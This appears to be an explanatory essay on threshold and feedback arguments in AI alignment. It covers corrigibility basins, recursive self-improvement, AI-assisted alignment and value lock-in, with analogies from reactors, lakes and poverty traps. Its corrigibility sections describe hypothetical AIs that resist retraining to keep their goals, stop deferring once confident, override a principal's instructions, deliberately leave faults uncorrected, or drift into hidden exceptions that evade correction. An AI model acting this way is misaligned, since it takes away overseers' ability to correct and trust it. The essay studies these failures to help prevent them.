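# Self-reinforcing threshold arguments in AI alignment: corrigibility, self-improvement, AI-assisted alignment and value lock-in

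## What a self-reinforcing threshold argument claims

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. In several well-known arguments in the field, some quantity, such as a system's willingness to accept correction or its skill at research, passes a certain level, after which each change in it causes a further change in the same direction. People have to sustain the process until it reaches that level, but then it continues on its own, towards a good or bad outcome.

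A self-reinforcing threshold argument relies on a feedback loop, in which a change in a quantity causes a further change in the same quantity. The usual example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. Engineers call feedback positive when the returning change is in the same direction as the original, and negative when it is in the opposite direction, as in a thermostat. "Positive" refers only to direction, so a positive loop can also drive a collapse.

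Four arguments about advanced AI take this form.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its principal, the person or group responsible for it. According to the self-reinforcing threshold argument, a nearly corrigible system helps its principal find and repair its remaining faults, and the repaired system helps more readily still, so a developer who starts close enough ends up with a fully corrigible one. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay that disputes the argument, traces it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pictured a basin that draws in whatever starts near enough.

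Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. The claim, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that this research will at some point become self-reinforcing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. In the boldest versions of the claim, capability then grows without limit.

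AI-assisted alignment means using AI systems to do the research needed to align later, more capable systems. If one generation is aligned well enough to do that work honestly and competently, its successor should be at least as well aligned, and can do the same for the generation after it. Human researchers would then need to solve alignment only once, for systems they can still understand and check.

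Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values or a holder of power stays dominant for an extremely long time. In the past, rulers have died and their successors have wanted different things. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI systems could remove that source of change by enforcing a fixed constitution, with later systems checked against stored copies of the original.

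### Why positive feedback need not run away

Positive feedback alone does not get any of these arguments to its conclusion. What matters is the gain of the loop: how much further change one unit of change produces after one trip round. Take a gain of 0.5. One unit of improvement comes back as half a unit, the half comes back as a quarter, the quarter as an eighth, and the additions shrink so fast that the total never passes 2. For any gain g below one, the total S consists of the original unit plus everything that unit sets off, and what it sets off amounts to g times S. So S = 1 + gS, which gives

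S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.9 therefore gives a total of 10, which is a large amplification but still finite. At a gain of 1, every trip adds one unit. At 1.1, each trip adds more than the last (1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33, reaching 117 on the fiftieth trip), so the total grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

Early on, loops with gains just below and just above one look much alike. With gains of 0.95 and 1.05, a single unit grows to 5.3 and 6.8 units respectively after five trips around the loop. After fifty trips, the totals are 19 and 221, and the smaller has nearly reached its ceiling of 20. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same difficulty in a model of AI research. The model's "reproduction number" compares how strongly an improvement in AI feeds back into research with how quickly the remaining research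 gets harder. Progress may look ordinary at first when this number has just risen above one, and money and computing power may produce very fast progress while it stays below one.

A feedback loop can matter a great deal even if its reproduction number stays below one. In one of Burtsev's simulations, which uses illustrative settings rather than measured ones, the number never reaches one, but feedback brings the more distant of two capability milestones forward from year 96 to year 74.

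### Three things called a threshold

A gain threshold is the point at which a loop's gain rises above one. For Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when a 1 per cent rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. Authors can mean quite different processes by "above one". The sum above counts plain additions, which at a gain of 1.1 grow by a steady 10 per cent on each trip round the loop. This is ordinary exponential growth. In the percentage version, exponential growth is only the borderline case, and the growth rate itself has to rise to count as acceleration.

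A gain threshold is also different from a level of ability, although people call both "thresholds". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an "introspection threshold", a formal capacity that a system needs before its self-improvement compounds. This is a hypothesis about what would raise the gain. In Burtsev's model, the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability, because it depends on the difficulty of the remaining research as well as the AI's skill.

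Some systems have a threshold of another sort, which depends on where they start. Let x run from 0 to 1, and let its rate of change be

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

The rate is zero at 0, 0.3 and 1, so a system that starts at exactly one of those values stays there. Everywhere else between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is positive, so the sign of the last factor, x − 0.3, determines the direction of change. If x starts at 0.25, its initial rate is about −0.009 and it falls to 0, while if it starts at 0.35, the rate is about +0.011 and it rises to 1. The starting states that lead to the same resting state form that state's basin of attraction, and 0.3 is the boundary between the two basins.

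Ecologists know this curve from species that do badly when sparse, for instance because of inbreeding. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* uses a growth function of the same shape, in which the population shrinks below a critical density and grows above it. *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects* (Fadai and Simpson, 2020) describes the simpler logistic curve for comparison. That curve has resting states only at zero and at full capacity, so even a tiny population grows. Reproduction feeds back on itself in both cases, but the logistic curve has no threshold for a small population to cross.

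A basin boundary can differ from a gain threshold, so measuring the gain at one state is not enough to locate the boundary. In the equation above, a small population near x = 0 shrinks, which means the gain there is below one, but a population at 1 recovers from any loss smaller than 0.7. *Backward bifurcations and strong Allee effects in matrix models* derives this result for a class of population models, in which a species can survive with a reproduction number below one if its density stays high enough.

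A system on the right side of a boundary may not stay there. A shock may push it across, as when a system at 0.35 drops to 0.29. The boundary may also move. If conditions change so that the 0.3 in the equation becomes 0.5, a system at 0.35 starts to fall even though no shock has hit it. Climate scientists often have such a change of conditions in mind when they write "tipping point". *Tipping points and cascading transitions* reports Lenton and colleagues' definition of a tipping point as a critical value of some controlling condition, beyond which a tiny disturbance produces a large change.

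A point of no return is the point after which the chance of leaving a state is close to zero. It requires neither growth nor a pull toward that state. The natural measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a state or institution ends, given that it has lasted until then. A regime with a steady hazard of 2 per cent a year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the hazard drops to one in 100,000 a year, the chance of lasting a further thousand years is 99 per cent, even if nothing about the regime is getting stronger.

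Feedback may still have lowered the hazard. In one essay, Forethought imagines a world government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How low the hazard must be to count as lock-in is partly a matter of choice. Forethought grants in the same essay that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes.

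These meanings are easy to conflate. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* describes tipping points in terms of runaway change, alternative stable states, and crossings that may be irreversible on the timescales that matter to societies. A forest may well have all three properties, but an argument about AI has to support each one separately.

### The premises

An argument of this form needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

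1. Someone can measure the quantity. This is harder than it sounds. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, the same improvement is exponential. So whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. For corrigibility there is no agreed scale at all, which makes "nearly corrigible" hard to pin down.

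2. The loop returns to that same quantity. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to optimise algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and in their model the narrow ability can accelerate on its own. It also matters where one draws the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal gain of 0.6, and each passes improvements to the other with a gain of 0.5. Neither laboratory is above one by itself, but the pair has a gain of 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for networks of research groups.

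3. The gain is above one, or something pulls the system towards one particular state. For a loop with several steps, the gain is the product of the gains of the steps, so one strong step settles nothing: 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 comes to only 0.84.

4. The conditions last long enough to matter. At a gain of 1.1 the additions take a little over seven trips to double. That is about seven months if a trip takes a month, and more than fourteen years if a trip takes two years. Meanwhile the gain may fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when AI exhausts the easy improvements, since code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double. For corrigibility, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that repair depends on faults that people can see, and runs out of fuel once they have fixed those. Ord adds a warning about evidence: without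 strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, no measurement over a limited stretch of it can confirm or rule out an explosion.

5. No stronger force opposes the loop. Such a force can be too small to notice at first and dominate later, as crowding does in a growing population. It can also be deliberate. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, which deals with the move away from fossil fuels, describes a tipping point as the moment when reinforcing feedback overwhelms balancing feedback, and allows that change of this kind sometimes stops before the system reaches its new state. Regulation could play that part for AI.

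### The same form in reverse

These premises don't favour improvement over decline. A loop with a gain of 0.9 turns an initial loss of one unit into a total loss of 10. The equation that carries x up to 1 when it starts above 0.3 carries it down to 0 when it starts below. A tyranny with a low hazard rate is expected to last as long as a good constitution with the same rate.

The hopeful arguments about AI therefore have gloomy counterparts that use the same mechanism. A system with some attachment to its present goals may resist repair, and a version that has escaped repair may resist the next attempt more skilfully. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it, which is the opposite of AI-assisted alignment. People who hand decisions over to AI may lose the skill needed to take them back. Anyone who accepts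 the hopeful version and rejects the gloomy one needs a reason, based on facts about AI systems and institutions, to think that the starting point is on the right side of the threshold.

### Which threshold each claim involves

The corrigibility argument is mainly about a basin boundary, meaning how close to full corrigibility a system has to start. It also depends on whether real training methods can put a system inside that boundary and keep it there when conditions change.

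The self-improvement argument is mainly about a gain threshold. It depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier by more than the remaining research gets harder, and on how long this continues.

AI-assisted alignment depends on both gain and starting point. Suppose each generation of AI passes on half of its faults to the next and one new fault appears each time. The number of faults then settles at two, by the same calculation as before. If each generation instead multiplies the faults it inherits, they grow without limit. In both cases, the gain determines the outcome. But the share of faults passed on depends on how well aligned the generation doing the research is, because a system with aims of its own may leave some faults in place on purpose. A good enough start would then keep the faults few, while a worse one would let them multiply, with a basin boundary between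 the two.

Lock-in is mainly about a point of no return. A loop may help push the hazard rate down, as in Forethought's world government, but a single event that removed the usual causes of political change would be enough without one.

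## How other sciences have tested for thresholds

Physicists, epidemiologists, ecologists and economists have between them developed four ways to test for a threshold. A researcher can measure the gain of the feedback loop, time the system's recovery from a disturbance, push some units across the supposed threshold, or reverse the cause and see whether the system returns to its earlier state.

### Measuring the gain

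On 2 December 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape through the surface or are absorbed by the surrounding material. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, which makes it the gain of the feedback loop. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises as the pile grows.

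The team could follow k, the pile's gain, while it was still below one, because uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously and the pile amplifies them. Each spontaneous neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, so the reciprocal of the total falls to zero as k approaches one. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the procedure. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading, to allow for the pile's growing size. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 229 at layer 29, 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54, a trend that would reach zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute.

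Even this gauge predicted the threshold accurately only once the pile was close to it. A straight line through the values at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero near layer 49, seven layers too early, while a line through the values at layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56. Fermi also concluded that earlier, smaller experiments had underestimated the materials' multiplication factors by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is at least five times the amount by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded one.

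The team could approach the threshold safely because any one of the cadmium strips could hold k below one. During the later stages of construction, they removed the strips only once a day, for a check. The team also had practice with earlier piles. Argonne, the national laboratory that grew out of the project, counts this as the 31st experimental pile.

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, plays the same role. It is the average number of people one infected person infects, and Burtsev's number for AI research has the same form. R depends on people's immunity and behaviour as well as on the disease. If one case would infect three people in a population with no immunity, R drops below one once more than two-thirds of people are immune. As long as R is below one, each imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself, so an average of five cases implies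 an R of 0.8. Health officials can therefore use the size of outbreaks to track how close R is to one while every outbreak is still dying out.

They need many outbreaks to do this, though, because chance matters so much when few people are infected. In a simple standard model, where infected people recover at a constant rate and R is above one, an imported case fails to start an epidemic with probability 1/R. At an R of 1.5, that is two imported cases in three. One outbreak that dies out is therefore weak evidence against an R of 1.5, but ten in a row would die out less than 2 per cent of the time.

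### Timing the recovery

The Chicago reactor reacted more slowly near its threshold. When the automatic control rod was one centimetre from the critical position, the neutron intensity took about three hours to respond. Many other systems also slow down near a threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists usually cannot measure a gain directly, so they measure this slowing instead.

The equation from the previous section shows why it happens. Write the boundary as a, which was 0.3 before:

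dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a)

Close to the resting state at 1, a small shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1 − a. When a is 0.3, the shortfall halves in about one unit of time. When a is 0.9, halving takes about seven units, and when a is 1, the system no longer recovers. Slow recovery also shows up in ordinary data. The effects of old shocks add to those of new ones, so the quantity varies more widely and each measurement resembles the one before. If a fraction φ of today's deviation remains tomorrow, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), which is 1.3 when φ is 0.5 and 10.3 when φ is 0.95. Rising variance and rising correlation between successive measurements are the best-known early-warning signals. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the theory in 2009.

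Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals in a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated it, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. By late summer 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass had dominated throughout, which the team had left alone for comparison. Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes. In the altered lake, the variance of chlorophyll was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and for parts of both summers chlorophyll's rate of recovery from small disturbances was close to zero.

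The signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, which is a success for the theory. But the change was already under way, so the experiment does not show that a manager would get the warning before the lake crossed the threshold. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that conditions were also close to ideal, because the team changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly and had a second lake under the same weather for comparison. They warn that outside shocks can produce false alarms, and that the signals can fail if something pushes the system across the threshold too fast or if the measurements are poor.

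Early warning signals have a worse record outside such experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the methods on plankton records from lakes around the world, and note that the signals often perform inaccurately on real observations. One reason is that a system can slow down even when it has no tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation twice, adding fresh water each time. The circulation tipped in the run with strong feedback and changed smoothly and reversibly in the run with weak feedback, but three standard warning signals rose significantly in both. Changes in record-keeping can also produce a false warning, since variance may rise just because later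 years have more data points. Unlike Fermi's index, the signals don't show how far away the threshold is.

### Pushing units across the boundary

Economists have long suspected that households must pass a threshold of wealth to escape poverty. A household with almost nothing may be unable to afford the one purchase that would raise its income, and may lose any small gains it makes, while a slightly richer household can invest and keep getting richer. Observation alone rarely shows whether such a threshold exists, because households near it would drift away in both directions, leaving few for researchers to observe there.

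Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, studied a programme that brought thousands of households close to a poverty threshold at once. In 2007 the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC gave very poor women assets worth about $490 (in dollars adjusted for local prices), and 91 per cent of them chose a cow. The researchers had randomly chosen which areas would get the programme first. They compared each household's assets just after the transfer and four years later, and found an S-shaped curve with a threshold at $504, slightly more than the price of a typical cow. The transfer lifted 66 per cent of the households above the threshold. Over the four years, the assets of those households grew by an average of 16 per cent, while the assets of households still below it shrank by an average of 14 per cent. After 11 years the gap between the two groups had grown by about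 $540.

The evidence is weaker because nobody randomised what the households owned before they received the cow, and this largely determined who ended up above the threshold. A woman who already had a cart might also have had better land or more useful relatives. Balboni and colleagues answer that in villages without the programme, households with the same range of earlier possessions did not diverge. They also estimated separate thresholds for groups that differed in, for instance, education or savings. Among households with equal starting assets, those above their own group's threshold did better.

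Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* and concluded that where households lived explains the divergence better than what they owned. They also object to converting assets into logarithms, which raises a problem of scale like the one Ord found with chess ratings. They found no persuasive evidence of a threshold in seven similar programmes, six of them in other countries. They confirm that the Bangladeshi programme made people substantially better off on average, but a transfer can do that even if there is no poverty trap.

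A larger analysis by the economist Ed Jee is more favourable. *Poverty Traps*, a review by Bandiera, Burgess and other researchers from the Bangladesh study, reports that Jee pooled 27 randomised transfer experiments with nearly 75,000 households. About 59 per cent of households were below the estimated threshold for their site, but only 25 per cent were trapped. Many of the others could save enough to cross the threshold, or would have ended up equally well off wherever they started.

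Traps do not seem to be the usual explanation of poverty, however. Kraay and McKenzie (2014), in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, found that, of 110 countries, the poorest fifth in 1960 grew by 2.2 per cent a year over the next half-century, slightly faster than the average of 1.9 per cent. They also explain why feedback between wealth and investment so often fails to create a boundary. A household can get stuck if its only choice is between a cow and no cow, but most people can start small and reinvest. Of 2,200 small businesses in Sri Lanka, a tenth had begun with $100 or less. The best evidence for traps comes from remote places with few options. Bandiera and colleagues describe a 17-year study of 55 herding households in Ethiopia, where the boundary was 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family could migrate to better pasture.

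This kind of test therefore needs many comparable units, a push large enough to carry some of them over the threshold, and starting points unrelated to the units' other qualities. The Bangladesh study had the first two, but its critics dispute whether it had the third.

### Reversing the cause

A system that crosses a threshold can sometimes cross back. During the reactor's first run, the safety rods went in when the intensity reached a preset limit. This brought k, the reactor's gain, back below the threshold of one, and the intensity dropped at once.

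The equation with the movable boundary behaves differently. Suppose conditions worsen until a rises from 0.3 to just above 1. A system resting at 1 then falls all the way to 0 after the slightest loss. Returning a to 0.3 does not restore it, because 0 is a stable resting state for any positive a. For the system to recover, either conditions must improve beyond their original level, until a is below zero, or someone must raise x above 0.3 from outside. This is called hysteresis, and researchers can detect it by reversing the change in conditions step by step and checking whether the system retraces its path.

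Abrupt changes can be reversible. Rietkerk and colleagues give the example of Arctic sea ice loss, which appears abrupt in some climate models. Carpenter and colleagues did not design their lake experiment to test whether removing the bass or some other intervention would undo the change, so that is not yet known. Models suggest that prompt action can reverse some shifts of this kind but not others.

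A reversal test requires researchers to control the cause and observe the system for long enough afterwards. Recovery is slowest near the threshold, so a recovering system can look stuck if they stop observing too soon. The test can also be unsafe, because researchers may cause a permanent change before they learn that it can't be undone. That may be acceptable for one small lake. For something that exists only once, researchers have to rely on models or smaller copies, which may not have the same threshold.

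### What would count against a threshold claim

A claim that gain will reach one is weakened if the gain stops rising before then. If the uranium and graphite in Chicago had been too impure, Fermi's index would have stayed level or risen as layers were added, and no pile of that material could have sustained a reaction, whatever its size. A claimed basin boundary is wrong if similar units that start well to either side of it end up in the same state. A claim of irreversibility is wrong if a system that had really crossed the threshold returns even once.

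Some tests for a threshold work even if nobody knows where it is. When households tend toward the same stable income, one that has an unusually good year tends to earn less the next, so the chance of a drop in income rises with income. That chance should fall suddenly at a threshold, because households just above it are moving toward a higher stable income. Bandiera and colleagues report that the economists Arunachalam and Shenoy looked for this sudden fall among 7,500 rural Indian households over some 30 years and found none.

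Failing to see a runaway is much weaker evidence. The Chicago pile had no self-sustaining reaction at layer 54, when it was two layers short of the threshold. A negative result counts for more if the test was more likely to reach the threshold, assuming there is one. Suppose someone gives even odds that a threshold exists, and is sure that a runaway would follow if the test reached it. If the test had a 20 per cent chance of getting that far, seeing no runaway lowers the probability of a threshold only from 50 to 44 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the probability falls to 9 per cent. Karlan and colleagues accept this limit on their own seven negative results, since the threshold may lie outside the range of assets that the programmes produced.

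The same reasoning can protect a bad theory, because its defenders can always say the threshold is a little further out. They should have to say in advance roughly where it is, and the location has to make sense in every case the theory is supposed to explain. Kraay and McKenzie apply this test to the idea that countries stay poor because their people live too close to subsistence to save. Income per person hardly grew in Burundi or Nicaragua between 1960 and 2010, but it started at $347 in Burundi and $2,491 in Nicaragua. Anyone who blames this trap for keeping both countries poor must explain why subsistence costs seven times as much in Nicaragua.

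## The argument that nearly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal. If a system wants to make paperclips and its developers plan to retrain it to make staples, it can foresee that retraining would lead to fewer paperclips. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* quotes a recent version of this argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has worked on the problem since the 2000s. On this view, an AI will defend even a small error in its goals. Paul Christiano thinks a nearly corrigible AI is an exception and will help people remove its errors.

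### Christiano's premises

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, starts from an "act-based" agent, an AI that chooses actions by predicting what its principal would want it to do in the short term. Principals generally want an AI to tell them the truth and to turn off when they press the off button, so an act-based agent does both without a special mechanism for either. The argument from there has five steps.

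1. The AI predicts its principal's short-term preferences well enough to know that the principal wants to stay informed and in control.
2. It knows that its picture of the principal's other preferences is only approximate.
3. It knows that the principal would like the picture to get better.
4. It therefore helps to improve the picture, and when it designs another AI, it tries to give that AI the principal's preferences instead of its own flawed copy.
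5. The new AI starts with a better picture and does the same again.

Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion in those preferences would persist or grow. Christiano compares this to walking along a balance beam, and his own proposal to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble to either side leads back to the path.

Christiano defends the first step by arguing that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan. An AI clever enough to deceive its principal should also be clever enough to predict that the principal would object, and its predictions should improve as it becomes more capable. Whether the AI acts on these predictions depends on its motives, which the argument takes as given. Christiano also sets aside the possibility that a trained predictor will fail in unfamiliar conditions, though he thinks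 the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

He also acknowledges that some small changes to an AI would certainly tip it out of the ravine, and says the task is to design AI systems for which such changes are unlikely. Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone knows how to do that.

### Deference that runs out

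An AI might accept correction for other reasons, some of them fragile. For example, it might share its principal's long-term values and defer only because deferring usually serves those values. Christiano argues that once its values differ slightly from the principal's, the two become adversaries and the AI stops deferring.

Deference based on uncertainty has a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley over an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences it does not fully know. Suppose the AI thinks an action has probability p of being worth +1 to its principal and probability 1 − p of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 2p − 1. If the AI asks first, the principal vetoes the action if it is bad, so the expected value is p − c, where c is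 the value lost by asking. Asking is better only while 1 − p, the AI's estimated chance of being wrong, is greater than c. If c is 0.01, the AI stops asking once it is 99 per cent sure, even if it is mistaken.

A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) thinks this worry is overblown, because a good reasoner never stops learning from evidence. If people are plainly frightened by what the AI is doing, and the AI had given that a one-in-a-billion chance, it should conclude that it has missed something. Gillen replies that such an AI still stops being correctable at some point, whereas corrigibility is meant to keep correction possible despite the designers' mistakes, possibly including mistakes in how the AI interprets people's behaviour.

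### Corrigibility at MIRI, and as the only goal

MIRI's original notion of corrigibility, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out in 2015, differed from Christiano's. They wanted an AI that tolerates shutdown and correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports when they break, and preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Their test case was an AI with a stop button. Adjusting the AI's rewards so that it gains equally whether or not someone presses the button removes its reason to cause or prevent a press, but also its reason to keep the button working.

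Yudkowsky's broader hope was for an AI that understands it may be flawed, and so reports anything odd and avoids drastic actions. Gillen points out that this version has no basin of attraction around corrigibility itself, so engineers must get that property right the first time. If they do, they get the chance to correct everything else. Corrigibility is hard to keep because the AI would have to remain permanently unsure of some of its own reasoning while becoming confident about much else. Similarly, a person who follows moral rules only because they distrust their own calculations will drop the rules once they trust the calculations.

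*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, an approach it calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). Max Harms is a MIRI researcher, though the proposal is his own. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples of AIs that fail to meet this goal. One is told by its principal to throw away all the food in the pantry, but gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Another refuses its principal's request for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Both count as failures because each AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power to direct and correct it. An AI with corrigibility as its only goal is only as good as the people in charge of it, and Harms considers misuse the proposal's greatest flaw.

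Harms excludes other goals because they give an AI something to defend. An AI trained to be corrigible and ethical in equal parts would learn a crude version of ethics, and might then resist correction in the name of ethics. He thinks Christiano's act-based agent could fail in the same way. If it overrated happiness as a part of what people want, it could judge that revealing this error would leave them worse off.

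Harms also describes an opposing force, which is that learning to be competent at almost anything includes learning to protect oneself from interference. Even a corrigible AI should shelter its circuits from an electromagnetic pulse, and it may extend that habit to interference from its principal. He calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason and does not know which force would be stronger. He also does not claim to know how wide the basin is, so the argument does not establish even roughly where its threshold lies.

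### Two loops with one name

People use "basin" for two different feedback loops. In Christiano's loop, the AI makes the corrections by improving its own understanding of what the principal wants and designing better successors. In Harms's loop, engineers make most of the corrections, at least at first, while the AI lets them work and answers their questions honestly.

The engineers' loop requires less of the AI. One participant in an online debate about the basin compares the AI to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. As long as the probe accepts updates, engineers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language it accepts, but one bad update to the receiver ends the process. Similarly, if an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to follow all instructions. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy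 for early advanced AI that relies on this loop. Under this strategy, developers give top priority to catching and fixing misalignment, even if they cannot solve alignment in advance.

The loop still depends on which fault the AI has. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, imagines an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. The exception might never come up, so the AI would seem more than 99.9 per cent corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because removing it might one day endanger the frogs. The polite AI's fault is more noticeable, but people can fix it just by asking.

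A toy model shows what either loop needs. Let e be an AI's distance from full corrigibility, from 0 to 1. Repair needs both a fault to work on and an AI that cooperates, so suppose that each round removes 0.4e(1 − e) and introduces new faults of size d:

change in e per round = d − 0.4e(1 − e)

With d at 0.05, the change is zero at about 0.15 and 0.85. An AI that starts below 0.85 ends up at 0.15, which is better than most starting points but still short of full corrigibility. One that starts above 0.85 gets worse. If d rises to 0.08, the boundary falls to 0.72 and the resting state rises to 0.28. Above 0.1 the basin disappears, and even an AI that starts perfectly corrigible gets steadily worse. The numbers are invented, but more generally, a cooperative AI is not enough if each round of work introduces too many new faults.

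### Drift in a million directions

Byrnes doubts that corrigibility is stable even at the centre of the supposed basin. A corrigible neural network with a million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is in a basin only if something pulls it back after a drift in any of a million directions. If each direction independently had a 99.999 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about one in 22,000.

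One reply is that the directions are not independent. The ground must rise from a valley's lowest point in infinitely many directions, but valleys can exist because a single geological process can shape all the slopes at once. A critic of Byrnes adds that training and self-modification probably change a network in relatively few of the possible directions, because most changes would only damage it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, points out that an intelligent system also chooses many of its own changes. He gives the example that most ways of handling a glass would break it, but the glasses in his house are intact because people choose how to handle them.

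Byrnes accepts that a single cause could protect against drift in every direction. When a network trains to predict text, for example, each bad prediction leads to an adjustment, which protects its accuracy in all million directions. But this works because people can measure prediction error. Nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility, since a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions and get the same score. The AI would have to monitor itself, and drift could damage the monitoring too.

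In his story of how this might happen, a corrigible AI studies psychology to serve its supervisor better, and learns how much she cares about her best friend. It gradually comes to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if the supervisor ever turned against the friend. Without ever deciding to stop being corrigible, it resolves to help the supervisor in everything except that.

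Shah sees this as a general difficulty of keeping any goal stable, and expects more capable systems to be better at it. Byrnes replies that an AI might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable. The number of directions proves little by itself, but the lack of a measure is a more serious problem, because correction then depends entirely on the judgement of the system that needs correcting.

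### Close in behaviour, distant in design

By November 2025 Harms had found a problem with the picture of a basin itself. A ball rolls smoothly downhill if AI systems are arranged by how similar they are in corrigibility. But engineers have to work by changing parameters, and two systems that are similar in corrigibility need not be a small parameter change apart. A small edit might destroy an AI's corrigibility, and a small gain in corrigibility might require a very different AI.

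Harms gives an extreme case in which neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. A good network would then seem to be almost at the bottom of the basin, but the last step would require a different architecture and a new mind built almost from scratch. That step would be more like the shocks that push a system across a boundary than like a slow descent.

One commenter did not find this decisive, and argued that developers who make a large change need to be careful to return the AI to the basin. The commenter added that they may not need large changes if they want corrigible AI only up to a moderate level of ability, for instance to help with biology research. That seems a fair defence of a more modest plan, but developers can take this care only if they can tell whether the AI is in the basin, and they still have no measure of that.

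### When the visible faults run out

Gillen's main objection is to the engineers' loop. He imagines engineers building a new kind of cargo ship with plenty of money but only a lake to test it in. The ship must survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. Early versions leak, drag or handle badly under load, and the builders fix these problems easily because they can see them. After that, they can learn nothing more from the lake. To go further, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. They must estimate the greatest force of ocean waves, work out how strong each part has to be, test the parts separately, and allow for salt, rust and careless crews.

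For AI, the lake is a laboratory test of a system that has little power and has not thought much about itself. The storm comes after the system has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, improved its own design, examined its motives and gained many new options. Faults that did not appear in the laboratory may appear then. Gillen offers human parallels, such as a desire that someone notices only once it becomes achievable, or good habits that last only until the person examines them. He also imagines someone who consults an imaginary mentor only when the mentor would know better, and who therefore stops after coming to know more than the mentor.

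Progress on visible faults can be misleading. Suppose an AI has 100 faults, 80 of which show up in tests, and each round of work fixes half of the remaining visible ones. After seven rounds, the number of visible faults has fallen by more than 99 per cent, but about 20 of the original 100 faults remain. More remain if some repairs only hide the fault. Gillen thinks this is likely with current methods, because the easiest repair is to train the AI on examples of the bad behaviour. This removes the behaviour, but the developers cannot tell whether it also removes the cause.

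The AI could help look for hidden faults. But Gillen argues that the AI, like its developers, can only guess how most of the important changes ahead will affect its behavior.

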